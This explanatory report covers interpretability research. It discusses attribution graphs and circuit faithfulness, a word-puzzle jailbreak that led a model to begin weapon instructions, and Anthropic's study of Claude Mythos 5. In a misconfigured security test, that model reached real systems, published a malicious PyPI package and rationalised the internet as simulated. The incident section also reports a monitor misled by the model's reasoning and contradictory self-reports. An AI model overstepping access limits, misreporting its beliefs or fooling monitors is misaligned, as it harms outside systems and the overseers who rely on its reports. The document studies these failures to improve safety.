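In the other failure, a trick prompt asked for instructions for making a weapon but hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. Haiku refused the request when it was stated plainly. When given the puzzle, it wrote out the hidden word, gave one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. Lindsey and colleagues built separate graphs for several tokens in the reply, and the explanation differed between tokens.

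Haiku assembled the hidden word from its letters. Different features promoted different parts of the word, but no feature represented the whole word before Haiku wrote it. The features that normally detect harmful requests therefore had no representation of the whole word to respond to.

After the word appeared, features for the weapon became active, but features for *making* the weapon did not. Haiku had apparently failed to connect the subject with the user's request for instructions. Two features that might have led to a refusal were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were on the plain request. When the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon, the probability that Haiku would begin a refusal rose to 85%. Strengthening features for the weapon in general never raised it above 6%.

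Once Haiku had written the opening phrase of the instructions, the features for making the weapon were about 80% as active as they were on the plain request. It still had only about a 5% chance of refusing, because it also tended to finish what it had started. One word later, it broke off the instructions in about 30% of completions, but after the next word it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. It then had an opportunity to refuse when it started a new sentence.

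Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they left out the main route by which a new sentence enabled Haiku's refusal. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence and held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, only more abruptly. When they let the attention patterns change in response, Haiku kept following the instructions. The first test alone would have suggested that the sentence break hardly mattered.

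In the Karpathy case, a report could reasonably name one main reason Haiku failed to decline. Here, by contrast, the puzzle, the failure to connect subject and request, and the tendency to finish a sentence once begun each affected a different part of the reply. Removing any one of them might have prevented some of the harm. Which one counts as the cause depends on whether the question is why Haiku started to comply or why it didn't stop sooner.

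### Tools and scores since 2025

Building a graph no longer requires Anthropic's internal software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library and a website for exploring graphs. The tools were first demonstrated on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Outsiders can now check published graphs of open models, but they would still need the developer's help to trace a failure in a closed model such as Claude.

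Researchers have also automated much of the interpretation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand and usually needed one or two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, even when the method worked. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features from their descriptions. On questions that require an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas, this recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of completions to Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for human review. Automation could help reduce the selection problem, because researchers could process every prompt in a random sample and report how many of the graphs made sense.

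Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* grouped and labelled features by how they responded to a few purpose-written prompts. To test the labels, it ran 45,596 experiments on Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another. The labelled groups had the predicted effects in all four factual domains tested. These experiments used short factual questions, so it is unclear how accurate such labels would be on a long and confusing exchange. *ADAG* (2026) offers another automated way to describe graphs, which suggests that errors in the graphs will become more of a bottleneck than reading them.

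Some published coverage scores are higher than those in the telephone example. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for its best method, averaged over 100 prompts. Its lower scores don't necessarily mean a worse method, since the prompts and the number of active features differ.

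The number of active features matters because a graph can gain coverage by becoming harder to read. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its having 452 features active per token instead of 360. In the extreme case, described in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph that keeps every neuron in the MLP blocks has no error nodes and a replacement score of 1.0 before anyone has explained anything. The same paper builds graphs from neurons in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger open model, and finds neurons related to apology and distress in a reply that expresses distress. That extends the method to larger models, but a replacement score doesn't measure whether a person understood the graph, so it can't be used to update the estimate of a quarter of prompts.

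### When the investigator cannot choose the prompt

An investigator has to explain the prompt that caused the incident and can't switch to another, as a researcher can. The chance of success is probably well below a quarter, because incidents often have the properties that make the method fail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, unusual or disguised language, long chains of internal reasoning, and outputs with no single decisive token. It also lists questions about why a model did *not* do something, such as refuse. An incident involving an AI agent may have all of these properties, and its log can be many thousands of tokens long.

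Even a 25% success rate per token would fall quickly if an explanation had to cover several tokens, as it did for the trick prompt. If three tokens were decisive and their chances of success were independent, the rate would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The true rate would probably be between 1.6% and 25%, because a prompt that produces one readable graph may well produce others.

An investigator could instead explain a shorter prompt that produces the same failure, but the shorter prompt might fail for a different reason. Removing several thousand words could easily change the mechanism, since replacing even one can change the outcome. Lindsey and colleagues found that replacing one innocuous word in the trick prompt made Haiku likely to refuse after the opening phrase of the instructions, where it had previously continued about 95% of the time.

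Failing to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that it is absent. Haiku once claimed to have used a calculator to find a cosine, though it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku was probably guessing but couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a harmful goal caused an incident, and the method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time. If the graph shows no such goal, the probability falls only to 43%.

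The low success rate affects what a safety board could learn from a series of investigations. If the board could explain only ten of forty incidents, and those ten were the ones with readable graphs, its recommendations would address the failures that are easiest to trace, though the other thirty might have different causes. The low rate doesn't count against an individual mechanism that an investigator finds and confirms by intervening on the original model with the incident's own prompt.

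## Circuits that reproduce right answers and miss the errors

Anthropic's researchers checked how often their substitute model gave the same answer as the original, but only on prompts that the original had completed correctly. An investigator also needs to know whether an explanation reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits with good scores often reproduce nearly all of a model's right answers but few of its errors.

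### The indirect-object task

Zhang and colleagues' main example is indirect object identification, the name-copying task in GPT-2 small in which backup heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right continuation is "Sara", the name that has appeared only once, and "Courtney" is an error. For each prompt, they compared only the two names' scores and counted the higher-scoring name as the model's choice. GPT-2 small chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

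The published circuit for this task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at a particular position in the prompt. Most of the work takes three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "Courtney" has already appeared.
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "Courtney".
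3. Name movers copy the remaining name, "Sara", to the output.

The circuit also includes the backup heads and two "negative" name movers, which lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Researchers leave the MLP blocks running whenever they test the circuit, so it describes only the attention heads.

The right name's lead was 87% as large as in the full model when every head outside the circuit was replaced by an average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues already knew that the circuit was incomplete. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the right name's lead in each. The results were similar for randomly chosen heads, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left the two leads 3.09 points apart, a gap nearly as large as the full model's normal lead of 3.56.

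### Agreement on right answers and on errors

Zhang and colleagues score a circuit against the model's choice, not against the correct answer:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

If the model chose "Courtney" and the circuit gives "Sara", the circuit has done the task properly but failed as an explanation.

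The test covered the published circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. On the indirect-object task, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages (mean ablation), the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

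| Task and circuit | Replacement for the rest | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, published circuit | Averages | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Indirect object, published circuit | Values from another prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Indirect object, ACDC | Averages | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | Averages | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | Averages | 98.3% | 11.4% |
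| Docstring, published circuit | Averages | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, published circuit | Values from another prompt | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Averages | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Science questions, Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Values from another prompt | 80.3% | 54.4% |

Tossing a coin between the two names would reproduce half of the errors. These circuits reproduce fewer because they favour the right name so strongly.

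A circuit can do well on the standard faithfulness score and still miss the model's errors. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, an empty circuit scores 0, and a circuit scores 1 if its average lead for the right answer equals the full model's. The published circuit scored 0.956. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so a circuit could miss all of them and still agree with the model 99% of the time. Edge Pruning's circuits scored 1.486, because their lead for the right name was larger than the model's. A circuit can exceed the model's lead by leaving out parts that oppose the right answer, and those parts may cause the errors. In the invented example of the fifty-one components, a partial account likewise predicted the safe token.

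Faithfulness can also be a poor guide when researchers choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same automated method and found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts.

All three automated methods selected circuits to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. However, the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits included only 135 errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors therefore explains part of the gap between correct and error agreement, but not all of it, because the gap persists on tasks where errors are common.

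### Where the gap narrows or disappears

On one such task, multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the harder questions wrong in the set used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors. Circuits of most other sizes also matched a larger share of right answers than of errors.

In the docstring task, a four-layer model chooses the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates, and it is wrong about a third of the time. The gap between the shares of right answers and errors that a circuit reproduces can mislead here. For the published circuit, the gap shrinks from 41 points to 8 when patched values replace averages, but only because the circuit loses many of the right answers. EAP-IG's circuit is more encouraging because it matches a slightly larger share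 of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%), but it still disagrees with the model on about a third of all prompts.

Errors might also be hard to reproduce because the model chose them by a small margin. If "Courtney" scores only 0.1 higher than "Sara", almost any inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the result. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin.

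On the indirect-object task, the closeness of the model's decisions explains little of the gap between right answers and errors. The published circuit matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors. On the harder science questions, closeness explains the whole gap for one circuit from Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, lower than its 54.9% on errors, so it is unreliable on close decisions whether the model is right or wrong. Results for the easier questions were mixed, and Gemma 2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several circuit sizes.

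An investigator could make the same comparison before concluding that a circuit omits something specific to failures. If the circuit also does badly on right answers that were equally close, it is probably inaccurate in general.

### How the replacement values affect a score

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the parts left out, as it did in the fruit-fly network. Changing the replacements from averages to values patched from a prompt with three different names raised the published indirect-object circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%.

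Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had found similar swings in ordinary faithfulness in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They tested the same circuit but varied the replacement values, the positions affected, and whether they cut whole heads or single connections. The original method gave a score of 87%, while others gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

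These differences arise partly because the replacement value changes what the circuit must account for. Replacing the parts outside the circuit with averages over similar prompts preserves what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to account for why the model chose one name over the other. Replacing those parts with zeros removes the shared information, so the circuit must also account for why the model produces a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

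The choice of comparison prompt could also explain why the published circuit misses the errors. Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for important heads by patching in activations from prompts that differed only in the names. If both prompts mention a bone, a head that carries only information about the bone has the same activation in each, so patching it changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant.

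Earlier evidence suggested that the object matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits differ most from their models. The worst cases for this circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for another task, choosing a later year, gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

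Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a much larger effect of one object. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. (They counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure, so these rates aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures.) Removing the SAE feature most strongly associated with failure, which was labelled "cryptographic keys", lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with newly generated prompts, the word "keys" still reliably caused failures, but other features were most strongly associated with them. The "cryptographic keys" feature was therefore only a correlate of failure, even though its label suggests that the model misread the word.

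### Restoring 63 missing parts

To find out what the published circuit had left out, Zhang and colleagues searched for additions that would make it repeat the model's errors. Each of the 3,574 candidates was one attention head at one position in the prompt. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates, added them to the circuit and measured the result on 42,584 prompts, including 463 that the model got wrong. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised large additions and any loss of more than half a point in correct agreement. They then removed additions that contributed little, leaving 63.

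The final test used 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors.

| Circuit | Errors matched | Right answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With a constant push towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| With random additions of a similar structure | 17.3% to 41.3% (median 29.3%) | not reported |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

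The repaired circuit reproduces 169 of the 225 errors, 137 more than before, but it no longer reproduces 106 right answers. It therefore agrees with the model on a net 31 more of the 26,000 prompts, so a score averaged over all prompts would barely change.

The second row of the table shows that making the circuit choose the repeated name more often, with the same loss of right answers, reproduces few of the model's particular errors. A general shift toward that name therefore does not explain the gain. The additions also raised error agreement when patched values replaced averages, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose too. The loss of right answers is less certain. On a further 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, above the half-point limit set for the search.

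Adding heads at random roughly doubled error agreement, which suggests that information relevant to the errors is spread widely among the heads. Adding the selected heads raised agreement much more, so some heads matter far more than others. Still, reproducing three-quarters of the errors took 89 heads at particular positions, compared with 26 in the original circuit.

### Two omitted computations

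Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. One omitted computation changes the name mover heads' queries, and the other changes their keys.

The first route begins with the object. In the example, added heads carry information about the bone, which alters the information the inhibition heads receive about "Courtney". The inhibition heads then no longer steer the name movers away from that name, so the name movers copy "Courtney" instead of "Sara". To test this route, the researchers patched the altered part of the inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the published circuit. This alone made the circuit give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

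They also tested whether the object was responsible. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the added heads had retrieved from the object's position with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the inhibition heads at their earlier output, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most, but not all, of the object's effect therefore passes through the inhibition heads. It is still unclear which property of the object matters.

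In the second computation, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, which changes the name's keys. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the name less, while the negative name movers retrieve it more and lower its score. Patching in only these keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching in the keys at other positions reproduced none.

Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the errors must appear in both counts. On those prompts, either change alone made the published circuit fail, which is consistent with overdetermination. But the two patches show only that each change is sufficient in a reduced circuit. Confirming overdetermination in the full model would require testing whether the error persists when either change is removed.

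Many heads supply the missing information, but its effect passes through four inhibition heads that were already in the published circuit. A list of important components would have included those four heads without explaining why they failed. For most of these errors, it would be more useful to report that information about the object interfered with the suppression of the repeated name than to list 63 heads. The experiment with the snack directly supports this explanation on many of the prompts.

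This finding covers 120 errors, which are 88% of those the repair recovered but only 53% of the 225 the model made. The repaired circuit still misses 56 errors, which may have other causes.

Researchers can also use a circuit based on right answers to predict some failures. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reasoned that a mechanism for rejecting repeated names should fail more often if both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts where Mary was the right answer, and the model's error rate rose to 23%. The rate was 0.4% when they repeated the other name instead. The mechanism itself was ill suited to these prompts, unlike in the bone example, where it received an input that the circuit's description omitted.

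### Rival explanations or views of one mechanism

A different search might have repaired the circuit with different heads, and an investigator would need to know whether the two repairs were competing explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with the 75 circuits they extracted for copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats, yet each circuit did about as well on the data used for another repeat as on its own data.

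Connections found using only one range of token frequencies improved accuracy on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. These results suggest that each circuit shows part of the same mechanism, and that the extraction method picks somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

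To check that they could recognise two mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules in these networks had little in common, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Testing for such transfer is a reasonable way to distinguish rival explanations from different views of the same one.

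But the transfer tests measured whether a circuit gave the right continuation, and all but the smallest model were right at least 92.9% of the time, so the tests establish equivalence mainly for successes. Two circuits can be views of one mechanism for success and still imply conflicting explanations of a failure. On the indirect-object task, the published circuit and EAP-IG's circuit would look equivalent by the tests' standard, since they match 99.5% and 99.1% of the right answers, but one reproduces 15.2% of the errors and the other 41.7%.

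Even correct answers may not all come from the same mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. Nobody knows whether the errors would form their own groups.

### Necessary but not sufficient

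Zhang and colleagues recommend treating error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. A circuit can pass for the wrong reason, particularly when there are only two possible answers. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, they added a fixed bonus to the score of each answer letter on the harder science questions. This raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and also raised correct agreement, but the bonuses don't explain how the model reached any answer.

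The problem is worse for a single incident, because matching one output is easy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may happen to match the full model's output on one prompt while computing something very different. An investigator would learn more from a circuit that also reproduced the model's outputs on variations of the incident prompt, both those that lead to the failure and those that don't.

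A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a proposed circuit gives the harmless answer on the prompt that caused the incident, it is missing something that mattered under that ablation method, even if its average score is high.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from answers one token long. The detailed account of missing computations covers only one circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Failures in larger models might be more compact. Nobody has yet run this test on a harmful reply or on an AI agent's actions, where it would be harder to decide what counts as the same error.

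## The Claude Mythos 5 package incident: what the reruns and activation readings showed

An AI agent's failure can extend over thousands of actions, and nobody has yet extracted a circuit that reproduces such a failure. Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In the assessment, published in September 2026, its researchers mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. They also asked the models follow-up questions, restarted them from edited records of the runs, and examined some of their activations.

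The worst of the four incidents happened during a misconfigured test. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Mythos 5 had no internet access, but in fact it did. Over the run's 1,881 actions, the model alternated between using its tools and writing out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought. In that reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

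### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described this incident and two others as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) On this account, Mythos 5 believed the real systems it found were part of the exercise, arguably with reason, because the prompt had ruled out internet access. Anthropic added that the lengths the model went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

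In September, Anthropic still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but it now thought the error had also exposed a failure in the model itself. Part of that failure was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The rest was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the model had believed because it had based the claim entirely on what the model wrote. It had made the claim quickly to disclose the incidents soon. A chain of thought can omit some of what influences a model's actions, and it can also be persuasive. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 50% when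 researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

Both accounts include the configuration error, which passes the but-for test because the model could not have reached PyPI without a connection. They differ on whether the model's disposition was also a cause. Researchers gave other Claude models the transcript up to action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading a package, and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these reruns, most of the other models in 53% to 67%, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. Many models would probably have acted differently on that turn, so the disposition looks like a but-for cause too. The evidence is limited because each model took only one turn and was continuing work that another model had begun.

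### The same evidence in and out of context

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation and asking whether a real or a simulated system had produced it. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of actions, attributed it to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

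The 78-point gap probably overstates the bias, because the two situations differed in other ways. The separate copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The copies also hadn't seen the original prompt, which gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the prompt could justify believing that the system was simulated. Suppose each output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of a real system at 80% after seeing one output. Someone who started at 1% because of the prompt should put it at about 4%. But after five such independent outputs, that second person should put it at about 91%.

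The prompt can therefore excuse discounting the first few signs but not hundreds of them, unless the signs are related. They might be, because a test designer who adds one realistic detail may add many. In July, Anthropic pointed out that security tests often include such details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence by itself.

The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, an unreleased Claude model involved in another incident, because it spent part of its run explicitly investigating whether its internet was real. Separate copies judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to a real system, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

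The chain of thought also contains more direct signs of bias. At action 81, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against automated registration resembled what it would find on the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would not be okay, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, the model's reasons included the year, 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never tested this conclusion systematically.

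### Answers that changed with the context

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, then almost to zero after a compaction near action 870, in which a summary replaced older parts of the transcript. It was still near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, but jumped to about 40% after a second compaction near action 1,690.

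That jump is hard to explain if the model held a settled belief throughout the run. Compaction changes only the text in the model's context and adds no evidence about the outside world, so the answers probably depended on that text at least as much as on any lasting belief.

The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when researchers described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

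Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. Alternatively, the model may have had no single belief to report. If so, it would be wrong to say either that it believed in the simulation or that it was lying.

### Edits that changed the words but not the actions

Questioning a model shows only what it writes about its situation, so researchers used resampling to find out what its actions depended on. Resampling means running a model again from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with the text edited. They restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, and followed it for five turns. They added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, to some reruns and signs of a simulated one to others.

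In reruns from action 67 with added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of reruns whether the added signs pointed to a real system, a simulated one or neither. In reruns from action 58, it did so more often, at 74% to 89%, but the rates for the three conditions again did not differ significantly.

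A more explicit edit did change the model's actions. When researchers added a line stating that the connection led to a live host on the public internet and not to a replica, Mythos 5 never pursued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

One explanation is that the model had a high threshold for stopping. Suppose it goes ahead unless it is at least 95% sure that its target is real. Evidence that moves it from 10% to 60% would change what it writes without changing what it does, while an explicit statement would stop it. On this explanation, July's diagnosis was partly right, because certain knowledge would have prevented the upload. But the model would also have gone ahead while thinking that its target was probably real, which fits the September charge of recklessness. (The explicit line might instead have worked as a hint from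 the organisers, which the model obeyed without revising any belief.)

In unedited reruns from action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox less than half the time, so the recorded run was only one possible outcome. An edit that reduces the rate of a harmful action to 0% supports a claim about what would have happened in the actual run, but an edit that reduced it from 45% to 30% would support only a claim about how likely the action was.

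The exact rates are uncertain. In the comparison between models, which started from the same action, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of reruns, so the two experiments apparently counted different things. Anthropic used other language models to classify the results and is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any absolute rate.

Its researchers also built a simulated version of the scenario, in which an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but never while describing both the infrastructure and the people it encountered as real. In about three-quarters of the harmful runs it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors.

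This association has two possible explanations. The model may act because it thinks the environment is fake, or it may already be going to act and claim that the environment is fake as a justification. The edited reruns give some support to the second explanation, since the model's confidence that it was in a simulation could change to open doubt while its actions continued.

### The momentum effect

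Researchers suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. They restarted it near its harmful actions and inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between that message and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
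| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction it would otherwise follow. Researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

The experiment doesn't distinguish momentum from distance, because an instruction might have less effect as more text follows it, whatever that text contains. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's own work with three turns of unrelated material, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Momentum also varies between models. Opus 5 held back every time at action 67 when given Mythos 5's history, but almost never did at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript.

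If momentum is real, the cause of the upload is spread over many turns, much as arithmetic is spread over many neurons. Each turn would add text that makes the model more likely to continue in the next. The model took more than 1,300 actions between committing to the plan and publishing the package, and there may be no single action that decided the outcome.

The effect also complicates one proposed remedy. In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But a statement in the original prompt would have been dozens of turns old by action 67, and the reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. The statement might still have worked by stopping the model before momentum built up.

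### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

To look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, researchers examined its activations. Their main tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, whereas an NLA rewrites it as a passage of English. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

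1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description, and tries to produce the original activation from it.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The reasoning is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description, the description must contain much of what is in the activation. For three earlier Claude models, NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance at one layer. The assessment of the incidents gives no such figure for Mythos 5.

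The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't check whether the description is true. Before this training, researchers teach both parts using another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, so the descriptions may tend to sound like plausible commentary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many specific claims were false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA's description might include a king the passage doesn't mention. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims but found that extended training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

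Intervention experiments have supported some NLA readings. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the description captured something the model was using.

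Establishing that an NLA has read a belief is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mention being tested more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and tend to mention it less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation that recorded only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. Similarly, an activation in Mythos 5 might record that a web page has realistic details without amounting to a belief that the page is real.

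### How the T-lens scores a word

The other tool, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a collection of text. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes a version for an open model that uses cosine similarity:

score(word) = cos(x, t)

Here x is the activation and t is the template for the word. An activation that resembles those that usually precede "perhaps" gets a high score for "perhaps", even if the model writes something else.

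A T-lens can score only the words on a list researchers have fixed in advance, and it can easily miss a concept. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested one on five open models, using prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". The intermediate concept reached the lens's top ten in only 21.7% of cases, although they were comparing the lens with their own method.

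### Signs of unwritten doubt

The two tools gave three main results for Mythos 5.

| Signal | Where researchers looked | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of uncertainty, such as "probably" | Sentences calling the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: "this is real" | Actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 (19%) |
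| NLA: rationalisation | Answers calling the environment simulated and the actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |

The T-lens result is a difference of 3.4 percentage points. If the control is fair, about 70% of the signal would have appeared anyway. The rest might reflect hidden doubt, but "probably" is also a natural word to use in a sentence that infers something about the environment.

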